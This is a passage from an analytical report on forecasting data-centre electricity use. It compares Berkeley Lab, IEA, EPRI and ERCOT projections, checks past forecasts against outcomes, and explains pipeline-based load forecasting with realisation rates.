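The economy affects these projections only through the shipment forecast, which reflects what market analysts expect buyers to order. The equations do not include income, interest rates or electricity prices. IDC's analysts gather server makers' production plans, chip factories' output and capital spending, and suppliers' production of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and they consult people in the industry. They estimate revenue from accelerators, then divide it by an average selling price to get the number of units.

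Chip revenue and the number of chips shipped can move in opposite directions. If buyers spend $300 billion on chips at an average of $30,000, they get 10 million. If spending rises to $450 billion but the average price doubles, they get 7.5 million. A forecaster who looked only at spending would expect the second batch to use 50% more electricity. Whether it does use more depends on how much more power each chip draws.

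Customers place orders six months to two years ahead, and Smith and colleagues warn that forecasts beyond that horizon are especially uncertain. Their data end in November 2025, so firm orders run to somewhere between mid-2026 and late 2027. Assuming a five-year lifetime, the accelerated servers running in 2030 will have shipped in 2026 or later. If shipments grow smoothly from 1.5 million in 2024 to 4.4 million in 2030, between 70% and 95% of those servers had not been ordered when IDC made its forecast.

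Smith and colleagues chose not to add market shifts of their own to IDC's server forecast, so their projection reflects a recession or structural break only if IDC's analysts foresee one. IDC's forecast stops in 2029, and the paper extends it at its existing growth rates, which rules out a break in the final year.

Forecasts built from shipments also leave out demand for AI services. The forecaster assumes that companies will find enough work for the servers they buy. *Energy and AI*, a report by the IEA (2025), estimates that an efficiently run language model could generate more than 4,250 trillion words with 100 TWh, or about 1,400 a day for everyone on Earth. The agency expects accelerated servers to account for almost half of a 530 TWh rise in data-centre electricity use between 2024 and 2030. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, estimates that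 the electricity data centres use today could generate more simple text than all the world's adults could read in a year, and concludes that the projected growth depends on newer uses such as AI agents, which need far more energy per request. Kauf may well be right, since those uses are spreading quickly, but shipment data can show only that companies are buying the capacity, not that users will fill it.

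### What changed between Berkeley Lab's editions

The two editions agree closely about 2028, but the agreement hides large revisions that partly cancel out.

| | 2024 edition | 2026 edition | Effect on electricity use |
|---|---|---|---|
| All servers shipped in 2028 | about 7.6 million | 9.1 million | Higher |
| Accelerators counted | GPUs only | GPUs and ASICs | Higher |
| Newest Nvidia GPU generation | H100 | B300 | Higher |
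| GPU shipments | Earlier IDC forecast | Far fewer units | Lower |
| Lifetime of new accelerated servers | 5.7 years | 5 years | Lower |
| Utilisation in inference | 40% | 20% by 2030 | Lower |

Cutting the assumed inference utilisation from 40% alone lowers the example server's average power from 4.9 kW to 3.9 kW. Smith and colleagues made the cut because several industry experts told them that inference servers sit idle much more than the team had assumed. They add that no verifiable data exist to confirm this.

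The revisions also changed the starting point. The 2024 edition projected a range for 2024, its first year beyond the data. The new estimate of 192 TWh is at the low end of that range, so the older model overestimated that year. This is limited evidence, because it covers only one year and the new estimate comes from a revised version of the same model.

IDC's forecasts changed most. Between the editions that Berkeley Lab bought, IDC's forecast of GPU and ASIC shipments in 2030 fell by as much as half, but its revenue forecast rose substantially over the second half of 2025. Smith and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards fewer, more powerful and more expensive chips. Judging by the effect of the 15% cut, halving shipments would have lowered the projection for 2030 by more than a third if each chip's power draw had stayed the same.

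Chips are an awkward unit for a long-range forecast because a manufacturer can put several dies, the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits, into one product and sell it as a single GPU. IDC's analysts told Smith and colleagues that IDC now forecasts high-end GPUs in B300-equivalents, based on the number and size of the dies. The supply of dies limits production and power rises with die size, so this unit should be a steadier guide to electricity use than the number of chips. On that basis, Smith and colleagues hold the power of the newest GPU servers almost constant after 2026. Their projection will be too low if later generations draw more power for the same area of silicon.

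### The IEA's world projections

The IEA's model has the same structure. It multiplies the equipment stock by its operating characteristics and adds cooling and auxiliary equipment, according to the *Data centre modelling approach presentation* (2025). The stock and operating data come from IDC, and the world projections also consider how far each economy has adopted digital technology. In *Energy and AI*, the IEA credits Berkeley Lab with the method. The IEA follows industry forecasts of server shipments to 2028 and then continues the trend.

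In its central projection, the Base Case, data-centre electricity use rises from 415 TWh in 2024 to 945 TWh in 2030. The number of servers grows by more than 60%, and about a third of that growth occurs because operators keep servers longer. Total capacity, including cooling, grows faster, from about 100 to 225 GW, because AI servers need much more power. A server with eight accelerators can have a rated power above 10 kW, while one with two stays below 2 kW. Average PUE falls from 1.41 to 1.29. Without that improvement, the same equipment would need about 1,030 TWh in 2030.

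The IEA updated its forecast twice in 2026, to 950 TWh in April and to 1,000 TWh in November's *World Energy Outlook*. These forecasts require growth of 14% and 16% a year from 2025. Five large technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* forecasts a further rise of 75% in 2026, to about $700 billion.

Shortages explain why a large increase in spending changed the projection so little. The IEA's calculation uses servers delivered rather than dollars spent, and several suppliers can't expand quickly. In April the IEA reported that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory would last at least until the end of 2027, and that delays had worsened across energy supply chains. When factories are at full output, extra spending raises prices and lengthens queues before it adds servers. The November report, quoted by Asianet Newsable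 (2026), names advanced chip packaging, memory chips and power equipment as the main bottlenecks and states that "they moderate our outlook for data center electricity consumption".

The agency expects another $4 trillion of data-centre investment by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable. TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030* reports that the agency expects capacity to grow by 120 GW over the same period, from 120 GW today. Together, these forecasts imply a cost of roughly $33 billion per added gigawatt, including chips, buildings and energy equipment. If shortages raised costs by a fifth, the same money would pay for only 100 GW of new capacity.

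The explanation is convincing for the next two or three years, but it makes the projection depend on how long the shortages last. In April the IEA said the bottlenecks made more aggressive near-term growth less likely, but that demand could exceed its projection after 2030 as suppliers invest to relieve them. Delays could also be worse than the Base Case allows. *Energy and AI* estimated that grid and equipment problems put about 20% of planned additions at risk of delay, which would cut the 2030 figure by roughly 100 TWh if none of that capacity opened in time. The agency's Headwinds case, with weaker AI adoption, gives about 670 TWh, and its Lift-Off case, with stronger adoption, gives about 1,260 TWh.

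Satellite images provide a check that does not depend on market analysts. TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı* reports that the International Energy Agency (IEA) combined data on AI-server shipments with images of 93 large AI sites under construction or expansion. Their capacity grew tenfold in two years to 17 GW and should reach about 50 GW when construction is finished. The remaining 33 GW is more than a quarter of the 120 GW that the IEA expects the world to add by 2030, so a good part of the projected growth is already visible at building sites. But the electricity projection also depends on how many servers each building holds and how heavily they are used, which the images can't show.

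### Why the American projections differ

The IEA estimated that American data centres used around 180 TWh in 2024, and projected in April 2025 that they would use about 240 TWh more in 2030. Smith and colleagues give the agency's 2030 figure as approximately 430 TWh, a third below their own 649 TWh. They describe the two methods as broadly consistent and attribute the gap to different assumptions about shipments of servers and accelerators.

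Different starting points account for little of the roughly 220 TWh gap between the two forecasts for 2030. Berkeley Lab's estimate for 2024 is 12 TWh higher than the IEA's, and if that difference grew at the IEA's rate it would reach about 30 TWh by 2030. The other 190 TWh comes from faster growth, which is about 22% a year in Berkeley Lab's forecast and 16% in the IEA's.

Newer data must explain part of this gap. The IEA used IDC's 2024 shipment forecasts, while Berkeley Lab used forecasts from late 2025, which included chips that draw much more power. But newer data probably don't explain all of it. The IEA's April 2026 update also drew on another year of evidence, yet its world total rose by only 5 TWh. If newer shipment data justified adding 200 TWh in the United States, the world total should have risen by much more, unless the IEA had cut its projections for other countries by nearly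 200 TWh.

The two forecasts also treat ASICs differently. A global model has to divide the chips among countries, whereas Smith and colleagues assign all of them to the United States because they have no data on how many go elsewhere. ASICs account for about 100 TWh of their projection, so moving a third of the chips abroad would lower it by only about 30 TWh.

Supply limits probably matter more. The IEA weighs industry forecasts against constraints on chips, equipment and grids. Smith and colleagues use IDC's latest accelerator forecast without adjustment in the reference case, and add no limit for grid power. IDC's analysts allow for the supply of dies, so the Berkeley Lab figure does reflect that constraint, but it assumes that every server IDC expects to ship will be installed in a building with a power connection.

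The two projections are hard to reconcile. Berkeley Lab's 649 TWh for the United States would be 68% of the IEA's April 2026 projection of the world total, compared with the 45% share that the agency estimated for 2024. That would leave only about 300 TWh for all other countries, while the IEA's 2025 projection for them was more than 500 TWh. Adding that earlier projection to Berkeley Lab's American figure gives a world total of nearly 1,200 TWh. Either American growth will be slower than Berkeley Lab projects, or world use will exceed the IEA's central case, or growth elsewhere will be slower than the IEA projected in 2025.

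Smith and colleagues cite a 2026 range of roughly 390 to 800 TWh from the Electric Power Research Institute, an American industry research body. That range includes both figures, so it rules out neither. The IEA's projection is about 90 TWh below the bottom of Berkeley Lab's combined range, although it comes from nearly the same method. Planners who took 521 TWh as the lowest plausible outcome would be relying on one set of shipment forecasts.

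## How equipment-based forecasts fared at four turning points

Stock models have been in use long enough that some of their projections can now be checked. Growth in American data-centre electricity use slowed sharply in the late 2000s and picked up again after 2017, and published forecasts missed both changes. One group of researchers, most of them linked to Berkeley Lab, produced nearly all the forecasts and many of the later estimates used to judge them, so the two may share errors.

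### The dot-com bust, 2000–2002

During the internet boom of the late 1990s, companies rushed to build data centres, then called "server farms", and their developers asked utilities for large amounts of power. Internet share prices collapsed between 2000 and 2002, and many of the companies failed. Developers request the most power that a site might ever need, so their requests are a poor guide to consumption even when the site opens. Researchers had few measurements with which to check the requests, or Huber and Mills's claim that the digital economy would soon use half of the grid's electricity. Koomey (2008), in *Worldwide electricity used in data centers*, recalls that the dispute over that claim led to the first peer-reviewed measurements of data centres' electricity use. Mitchell-Jackson, Koomey and colleagues made some of them in Silicon Valley.

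The national figures show no lasting effect from the bust, and a forecast that growth would end with the failures of 2001 would have been badly wrong by 2005. Koomey estimated that American data centres used 28 TWh in 2000 and 56 TWh in 2005, growth of about 15% a year. The number of volume servers, the cheapest and most common class, doubled from 4.9 million to 9.9 million, and their average power rose from 186 to 219 watts.

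This is a weaker test than the later ones. Koomey's series has no figures between 2000 and 2005, so use may have dipped and recovered in that time. Growth may also have been even faster in the 1990s. The series omits the capacity that developers requested, so it can't show how far their requests overshot.

### The 2008 recession

In 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sent Congress a Berkeley Lab report on data centres. The report estimated that data centres used 61 TWh of electricity in 2006 and projected that their use would nearly double between 2005 and 2010 if historical trends continued. Koomey (2011) checked this projection in *Growth in Data Center Electricity Use 2005 to 2010*, a study for the New York Times, by calculating electricity use in 2010 under four sets of assumptions.

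| Case | Number of servers in 2010 | Electricity per server | PUE | US use in 2010 (TWh) | World use in 2010 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All trends continued | Grows as in 2000–2005 | Grows as in 2000–2005 | 2.0 | 135 | 398 |
| Best guess in 2007 | IDC's forecast of February 2007 | Grows as in 2000–2005 | 2.0 | 108 | 301 |
| Upper bound | IDC's later data | Grows as in 2000–2005 | 1.92 | 86 | 272 |
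| Lower bound | IDC's later data | No growth | 1.83 | 67 | 203 |

*Use in 2005 was 56 TWh in the United States and 153 TWh worldwide.*

The "best guess" case approximates the forecast in the EPA's report, while actual electricity use probably fell between the two bounds. Koomey had server counts for 2010 but little evidence on how much electricity each server used, so the upper bound assumes that use per server kept growing as before and the lower bound assumes that it stopped growing. The midpoints are 76 TWh for the United States and 238 TWh for the world, 36% and 56% more than in 2005. The American forecast of 108 TWh was 41% above the midpoint, 26% above the upper bound and 61% above the lower bound.

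Most of the error came from overestimating the number of servers. In February 2007 IDC expected 15.4 million volume servers in the United States in 2010, but its later data imply 11.5 million. Correcting only the server counts lowers the forecast from 108 to about 89 TWh, three-fifths of the way to the midpoint. Lower overhead and slower growth in electricity per server account for the rest.

The EPA's report also contained scenarios with greater efficiency, and Koomey's range for 2010 overlaps with one of them, called "improved operations". He describes the overlap as a coincidence. The scenario assumed that operators would run their servers and cooling much more efficiently, but electricity use was low mainly because companies had bought fewer servers than IDC expected, so comparing only the totals would suggest the wrong cause.

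Berkeley Lab's 2016 report compared its own server counts with the EPA's and attributed the EPA's higher numbers to their having been made before the financial crisis. Koomey's evidence complicates this explanation. The number of American volume servers grew 101% between 2000 and 2005. In February 2007, ten months before the recession began, IDC forecast that growth would slow to 56% between 2005 and 2010. Actual growth was 19%. More than half of the slowdown was therefore forecast before the recession started.

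The main reason for that earlier slowdown was virtualisation, software that lets one physical server do the work of several by running a separate "virtual" server for each task. Companies that adopted it needed fewer machines. Virtualisation kept spreading during the recession, so either could have caused the further drop from 56% to 19%. Koomey notes that IDC had forecast nearly the same growth for the United States and the world, and that the American shortfall was much larger. He thinks the crisis hit the American market harder. That is plausible, but faster adoption of virtualisation in the United States would have had the same effect on server counts.

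According to Berkeley Lab's 2016 report, server shipments grew 15% a year from 2000 to 2005, 5% a year from 2005 to 2010, with a conspicuous drop in 2009, and 3% a year after that. The report estimates that a server stayed in use for about 4.4 years. Servers that companies did not buy in 2009 would therefore have retired by about 2014 anyway, so a temporary fall in purchases would no longer have affected the installed base by then. Shipments did not return to their old growth rate, which points to a structural break. The recession may still have hastened the break, because a company short of money has a strong reason to make do with fewer machines.

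Later estimates make the forecast look worse. The 2016 report lowered estimated growth for 2005–2010 from 36% to 24%, and its figures imply that American data centres used about 67 TWh in 2010, which matches Koomey's lower bound. By that measure the forecast was 60% too high. A later study estimated worldwide use in 2010 at 194 TWh, below Koomey's lower bound of 203 TWh.

Some forecasts of the time were lower. Koomey's 2008 paper used the same IDC server forecast and expected world use to grow 76% by 2010, to 268 TWh. The 2011 "best guess" gives 98%. The difference comes from data storage and networking equipment, which the 2008 paper assumed would grow in step with servers and the EPA's report assumed would grow faster. The assumption of faster growth added more than 30 TWh, though nobody had studied this equipment closely.

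### The plateau, 2010–2018

After the slowdown, the same kind of forecast did well. In January 2010, IDC forecast almost no growth in the number of servers up to 2013, and Koomey concluded in 2011 that data centres' electricity use would keep growing slowly. Berkeley Lab's 2016 report found that American data centres' use rose only about 4% between 2010 and 2014.

The best-known account of the worldwide plateau, *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues, 2020, in *Science*), found that data centres' electricity use rose 6%, from 194 TWh in 2010 to 205 TWh in 2018. Koomey (2020), in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use*, reports that data centres in 2018 hosted 6.5 times as many compute instances (virtual machines running on physical hardware) as in 2010. Their storage capacity had grown 26-fold and their traffic 11-fold, yet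 they had only 30% more servers.

The number of compute instances grew 6.5-fold over eight years, or 26% a year, while energy use per instance fell 20% a year. As a result, total energy use barely changed. This balance was unplanned and required several separate improvements to happen at once.

| What improved | Change from 2010 to 2018 | What limits a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling and power losses | PUE fell 25%, from about 2.1 to 1.6 | PUE cannot go below 1 |
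| Servers needed for each workload | Down to a fifth | A server cannot be more than fully busy |
| Share of compute instances in traditional data centres | From 79% to 11% | Only the last 11% can still move |
| Server energy intensity | Down to a quarter | Depends on progress in chips |
| Drive energy per terabyte stored | Down to almost a tenth | Depends on denser storage |

*The gains overlap, so they cannot be multiplied together. Overall energy per compute instance fell to about a sixth.*

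The saving on overhead hid growth in the electricity used by equipment. According to Data Center Knowledge, a trade publication, servers, storage and networking hardware used 92 TWh in 2010 and 130 TWh in 2018, an increase of 41%. Subtracting these from the totals leaves overhead of 102 TWh in 2010 and 75 TWh in 2018. If overhead had stayed in proportion to equipment, data centres would have used about 274 TWh in 2018 instead of levelling off at 205 TWh. With the equipment of 2018, removing all the remaining overhead would have saved another 75 TWh and left consumption at 130 TWh.

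Virtualisation has a similar limit because it saves idle power. For 2007, the 2016 report assumes that a typical volume server drew up to 330 watts and that the worst performers still drew 67% of their maximum when idle. One of these running at 10% of capacity draws about 232 watts, so five draw 1,160 watts. A single server running at 50% can do the same work with about 276 watts, a saving of 76%. Once servers are half busy, further consolidation can at most replace two of them with one that is always full, which saves 40%. The saving is smaller in practice because operators keep some capacity spare for busy periods.

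Most of the improvement came from moving work out of companies' own server rooms and into cloud and hyperscale data centres, which have efficient cooling and keep their machines busier. Sartor, who co-wrote the 2016 report, said in its announcement (Berkeley Lab, 2016) that companies had treated data centres as a fixed cost, but cloud providers compete on price, and energy is one of the easier costs to cut. By 2018 the move was nearly over.

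Chips and storage can keep improving. Koomey, Schmidt and Das (2025), in *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers*, a report funded by the chipmaker Nvidia, estimate that computing efficiency at peak output doubled every 1.6 years up to 2000 and every 2.6 years after that. The slower rate still cuts the energy per computation by 23% a year. But a forecaster who projected the full 20% annual fall in energy per compute instance would have been relying on savings in overhead and idle power that were running out.

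Masanet and colleagues estimated that the remaining savings could hold electricity use roughly flat through one more doubling of demand, provided that governments and companies kept pushing for efficiency. At 26% growth a year, demand doubles in three years, so their estimate covered only the period to about 2021. Even that was too optimistic, because world electricity use has been growing again since 2018.

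There is also some doubt about how flat the plateau was. Mytton considers only two groups' global models credible. For 2020, Masanet's group estimates 196 TWh, while a group at the Borderstep Institute in Germany estimates 400 TWh. Mytton also cites an estimate that use in the European Union rose from 53.9 to 76.8 TWh between 2010 and 2018. If that estimate and the world totals are both right, use outside the EU fell by about 12 TWh over those years, even though American use was rising by 2018. One of the estimates is probably wrong. The American plateau is better supported because it rests on more detailed data.

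### The upturn after 2017

Berkeley Lab's 2016 report projected that American data centres would use 73 TWh in 2020, 4% more than the 70 TWh it estimated for 2014. IDC's forecasts ran to 2018, and the report extended them to 2020 at the same growth rate. In its projection, server shipments kept growing 3% a year, and better cooling and busier servers offset nearly all of the resulting increase in electricity use.

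The report's other plausible scenarios all had lower electricity use than its central projection. With better management, best practices or a faster move to hyperscale sites, use in 2020 could be as low as about 40 TWh, 33 TWh below the central projection. The only higher scenario froze efficiency at its 2010 level, and the report used it to measure how much the industry had already saved, more than 600 TWh over the decade. None of the scenarios had demand growing faster than expected. A reader could have taken 40 to 73 TWh as the range of likely outcomes.

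Actual use left that range within two years. Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, estimate that data centres used 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023. They plot a revised figure for 2020 without giving the number, and state that use from 2018 to 2020 was above every scenario in the 2016 report. Growth at a constant annual rate between their 2018 and 2023 figures would give about 106 TWh in 2020. The true value is probably lower, because growth was speeding up. Koomey, Schmidt and Das estimate that data centres used about 2% of American electricity in 2020, or roughly 80 TWh. Compared with these two estimates, the projection of 73 TWh was between 9% and 31% too low.

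That understates the error in the 2016 report's trend, because its starting point was also too high. The report put 2014 use at 70 TWh, which the 2024 edition revised to 58 TWh, according to Berkeley Lab's summary. If the 2016 report had started from 58 TWh and applied the same total growth of 4%, it would have projected 60 TWh for 2020, which is 25% to 43% too low.

Part of the error in the starting point came from a bad extrapolation. The 2016 report extended the 2000 to 2007 growth in the largest servers' power, about 7% a year, which produced wattages far above those of any server Shehabi and colleagues later found on the market. There were few such machines, but their wattages were high enough to raise the total noticeably. The 2024 edition also assumed lower PUE values and slightly fewer shipments.

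Shehabi and colleagues blame the missed upturn on AI. In 2017 servers with GPUs became numerous enough to affect the national total. The 2016 model sorted servers by price and number of processors and had no category for a machine that draws several times as much power as an ordinary one. IDC's 2014 forecast could hardly have included such a category, since few companies were buying these machines at the time.

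The 2024 edition attributes the growth up to 2023 to conventional servers as well as AI. According to Smith and colleagues, American data centres had 16.3 million servers in 2018, almost all of them conventional, and 30.9 million in 2024, of which 4.2 million had accelerators. The number without accelerators therefore grew by about 64% in six years. Some of this growth came from operators keeping conventional servers longer, rather than from demand. The assumed lifetime rises from 4.4 years in 2019 to 5.7 years in 2023, which alone would increase the number of installed servers by up to 30% if shipments stayed constant. The 2016 report had used 4.4 years throughout.

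The upturn would be larger if the figures included cryptocurrency mining. Equipment-based forecasts can count only the kinds of equipment their data suppliers track, and the shipment data behind Berkeley Lab's model leave out the specialised chips that miners use. The EIA estimated from the capacity of known sites that American mining used about 70 TWh in 2023, roughly as much as all the country's data centres used in 2018.

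The 2016 report ends by calling for research to make sure that the industry's success was not "simply a plateau before an increase in electricity demand resumes". But this warning did not affect the forecast, because the model could not represent it as a scenario.

### The latest trend, carried forward

The 2007 and 2016 forecasts missed for the same reason. Each forecaster combined a shipment forecast that reflected recent buying with recent trends in power and efficiency, so the projection resembled the previous few years.

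| Forecast | Growth just before | Projection | Later estimates | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA (2007), US use in 2010 | Doubled in five years | 108 TWh | 67 to 86 TWh | 26% to 61% too high |
| Koomey (2008), world use in 2010 | Doubled in five years | 268 TWh | 194 to 272 TWh | Between 1% too low and 38% too high |
| Berkeley Lab (2016), US use in 2020 | 4% in four years | 73 TWh | About 80 to 106 TWh | 9% to 31% too low |

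*The EPA figure is Koomey's approximation of its projection.*

In the presentation *2024 U.S. Data Center Energy Use Report*, Shehabi (2025), lead author of the 2016 and 2024 editions, revisits the trends described in two earlier reports. On the 2007 report, Shehabi notes that electricity use had doubled in five years and asks whether it would double again by 2011, which it did not. On the 2016 report, Shehabi notes that use had been nearly flat and asks whether it would stay flat to 2020, which it also did not.

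Recessions were a poor guide to when the trend would change. American data-centre electricity use doubled in the five years that included the dot-com bust of 2001. The slowdown of the late 2000s coincided with a recession but had begun before it, and the upturn of 2017 came during an economic expansion. Growth then kept accelerating through the pandemic recession of 2020.

Rapid growth may also help to end itself. Koomey, Schmidt and Das argue that the doubling of 2000–2005 pushed the industry to look for savings. In early 2006 the EPA held two public meetings on efficiency, attended by all the major companies, and the cheapest savings followed over the next decade. Koomey and his co-authors expect shortages of power and chips to have a similar effect on AI. Shehabi is more doubtful for now, because developers are using each gain in GPU efficiency to train larger models. Smith and colleagues'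 figures fit Shehabi's view so far, with American use up 14% in 2024 and a projected 22% in 2025, but the figures available in 2005, before the savings, would have fitted it too.

Shehabi considers forecasts of three or four years defensible, because they can draw on orders for chips and on buildings under construction, and calls anything longer "anyone's guess". But even forecasts over the shorter horizon can be wrong, as the EPA's projection was within three years of publication and the 2016 report's was within two. Berkeley Lab's current projection for 2030 extends four years past its publication and six past its last year of historical data. The earlier errors were in opposite directions, so planners have no standard correction to apply to it.

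## Forecasts from project pipelines and grid connection requests

Forecasts from equipment shipments usually cover whole countries, but a utility needs to know which of its substations a new data centre will use. Utilities and grid operators therefore forecast from individual projects. A developer who wants to connect a large new load files an interconnection request, which gives the site, the capacity and the intended start date. The pipeline is the list of requested or announced projects that are not yet running. Many of these projects are never built, so a forecaster needs a realisation rate, the share of pipeline capacity that is eventually built and used.

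American utilities have sharply raised their forecasts of peak electricity demand. *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running* (Wilson, Meyer and colleagues, 2025), a study by the consultancy Grid Strategies, adds up the forecasts that planners file with the federal energy regulator. In 2022 planners expected summer peak demand to rise by 24 GW over five years. The expected increase then rose to 38 GW, 64 GW and, in 2025, 166 GW. Wilson and colleagues attribute about 90 GW of the 2025 figure to data centres. According to ESIG's *Forecasting for Large Loads* (2025), 166 GW would be a 20% increase on the 2025 peak.

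### From requests to load

ESIG, an association of grid specialists, proposes common measures of whether, when and how completely large projects materialise. Forecasters have to estimate all three. They usually list the requests, remove duplicates, multiply each project's capacity by the realisation rate for its stage, delay the start dates and convert capacity to load.

Suppose developers have asked the utilities in one region for 5,500 MW. One developer has filed the same 1,000 MW early-stage project with two utilities. The early-stage projects are due to open in March 2030, but the forecaster expects them to miss that summer's peak because recent projects have started about six months late. Data centres that open reach only half the load they requested.

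| Stage | Requested | Without duplicates | Realisation rate | Expected to open | Open by summer 2030 | Peak load, summer 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under construction | 500 | 500 | 90% | 450 | 450 | 225 |
| Advanced planning | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 500 | 250 |
| Early planning | 4,000 | 3,000 | 10% | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 5,500 | 4,500 | | 1,250 | 950 | 475 |

*Invented figures, in MW.*

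The forecast for summer 2030 is 475 MW, less than a tenth of what developers requested. It rises to 625 MW a year later, once the early-stage projects open. Missing the duplicate request would add 50 MW to the 2031 forecast, while raising the early-stage rate from 10% to 30% would add 300 MW. The early-stage rate therefore affects the result most, and it is also the rate forecasters know least about.

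*Forecasting Large Loads in the Age of AI and Data Centers* (Bessasparis, Ramirez and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the consultancy E3, describes how four utilities forecast demand from large customers. AEP Ohio counts only customers who have signed letters of agreement and electric service agreements. Arizona Public Service forecasts each large customer separately from its request and contract milestones, then applies a discount. Georgia Power simulates its pipeline thousands of times and takes the median result. The simulations vary whether each developer chooses Georgia, chooses Georgia Power, starts on time and uses the full load. Dominion Energy blends high-growth and low-growth cases. The California Energy Commission's *Supporting Document for the 2025 IEPR Forecast* (2026) explains how the agency turns requests into forecasts of maximum demand and annual consumption.

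As with traffic and shipments, a recession affects the forecast only if the forecaster allows for one, by lowering the realisation rates or lengthening the delays. If a downturn halved the rates for both planning stages in the example, the forecast for 2031 would fall from 625 to 425 MW. Forecasters have no good evidence for such an adjustment, because the large AI projects behind today's rates have all come during a boom.

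### EPRI's scenarios for 2030

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) applies the method to the whole United States. In its February 2026 scenarios, EPRI assumes that different shares of the pipeline will be running by 2030, and its *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) lists the shares.

| Scenario | Under construction | Advanced planning | Early planning | Data centres' share of US electricity, 2030 |
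|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Most | 25% | None | 9% |
| Medium | All | 75% | 10% | 13% |
| High | All | All | 30% | 17% |

The range for 2030 is roughly 380 to 790 TWh, about two to four times the use in 2024. EPRI names the completion of announced projects as one of its main uncertainties, so it offers scenarios instead of a single forecast and concentrates on 2030 rather than later years. In its view, demand after 2030 depends on projects that developers have yet to announce.

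EPRI's new projections are about 60% higher than those in its 2024 edition, mainly because developers announced or started so many projects in the 18 months before publication. Energy Central reports that the 2024 edition's "Higher-Growth" scenario put data-centre use at 403 TWh in 2030. EPRI's slowest scenario is now 380 TWh, nearly as high as its rapid-growth scenario of about two years earlier.

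Some of the projected increase in electricity use comes from assuming that data centres will use their capacity more heavily. In *Powering Intelligence*, EPRI's summary of the study, Blanford, Wilson and colleagues put the nominal capacity of computing equipment at 35 to 44 GW in 2024 and 56 to 132 GW in 2030. Power use averaged about 21 GW in 2024, roughly half of nominal capacity. In 2030 it averages 77% of nominal capacity in the low scenario and 68% in the high one. At the 2024 ratio, the 2030 capacity would use only about 260 to 620 TWh a year. Some rise in the ratio is plausible, since AI training keeps machines busier than most other work does, but it is a separate assumption from the realisation rates.

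Blanford and colleagues find their forecast range roughly consistent up to 2028 with the 2024 edition of Berkeley Lab's report, which used chip shipments. This is better evidence than agreement between two stock models that share a data supplier. Both forecasts still reflect the same companies' expansion plans, so a change in those plans would make both wrong.

### A back-test and a ten-year forecast in Texas

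The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, has compared past requests with actual start dates and loads. RMI's 2026 review, *Planners Have Tools to Manage Large Load Forecast Uncertainty. Are They Working?*, reports that large loads due to start between 2022 and 2024 were about 220 days late on average, and that data centres reached only about half of the load they had requested. ERCOT's 2025 adjusted forecast therefore delays contracted loads by 180 days and halves requested load, which leaves 37% of all requested load in the forecast for 2030.

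In April 2025, ERCOT forecast that data centres' maximum load would rise from 8.2 GW in 2025 to 37.9 GW in 2030, or 27% of the system's expected peak. ERCOT and the consultancy DNV finished a new ten-year forecast in February 2026. In *Predicting the Unpredictable*, Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues started from a commercial database of 407 Texas sites and a log of 244 connection requests. They checked about 40 entries from each source against press reports, permits, satellite images and interviews with developers. They gave each project a start year and scaled the findings up to the whole list.

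| Installed capacity in ERCOT (GW) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10.2 | 13.7 | 19.4 | 39.8 | 44.8 |
| Base | 10.2 | 14.7 | 35.8 | 43.9 | 44.8 |
| High | 10.2 | 30.7 | 39.9 | 44.2 | 45.8 |

*Only projects already in the pipeline in 2025, including cryptocurrency mines.*

The cases differ mainly in timing. The high case is twice the low case in 2027, but all three nearly meet in 2030. They converge because the project list closed in 2025 and nearly all of its projects will have opened or failed by 2030, not because 2030 is easier to predict.

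The base case has Texas data centres adding 21 GW in 2027, 1.6 times the 13.1 GW that data centres added across the whole United States in the year to July 2025. RMI cites a May 2026 JP Morgan analysis that found more than 60% of the US capacity planned for 2027 was not yet under construction. The low case looks more realistic for that year.

For later years, Rosenberg and colleagues took national growth from published forecasts, including those of Berkeley Lab and the IEA, and estimated how much of it Texas would attract. They used a regression that relates each county's share of growth to its population, electricity price, fibre-optic lines and existing and planned data centres. Their forecast for Texas is 42 GW in 2030 and 48 GW in 2035, so growth slows sharply after the late 2020s. The slowdown comes partly from the regression, which gives Texas a shrinking share of national growth based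 on a single, exceptional year, so it isn't a forecast of a structural break. The team also warns that duplicate projects elsewhere in the country may have distorted the shares.

How capacity is converted to load makes the biggest difference to the forecast. ERCOT supplied meter readings from 54 operating data centres. Their daily peaks averaged about 20% of the approved connection in the first 1,000 days and rose to about 30% after five and a half years. The highest peak recorded to date at each site levelled off, on average, at 40% to 50% of its connection. Applying such factors to 48 GW of capacity, Rosenberg and colleagues forecast 14.1 GW of demand during summer peak hours in 2035, and 107 TWh over the year.

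That may be too low for AI. The sample contained 28 cloud sites, 13 cryptocurrency mines, 7 sites that rent space to several companies and only 6 AI sites. Miners often shut down when electricity is expensive, which lowers demand at the summer peak. If the 48 GW ran at half capacity during those hours, the load would be 24 GW. The ratios also describe only data centres that opened, so a forecaster who halves every request corrects for underuse but not for cancelled projects. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that this is one reason ERCOT's forecast kept climbing steeply after 2027 and theirs did not. ERCOT started from requests for 2027 to 2032, most of which contained too little information to check.

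### A Monte Carlo study of the Southeast

Another way to treat the uncertainty is Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn assumptions and counts how often each result occurs. Manickaraj, Baek and colleagues used it in *Determining Probabilistic Outcomes for Data Center Load Growth in the Southeast* to test utilities' plans in Alabama, Georgia and the Carolinas. They estimated how much of each utility's expected growth came from data centres, which totalled about 10 GW by 2031, on top of an assumed 4.3 GW in 2025.

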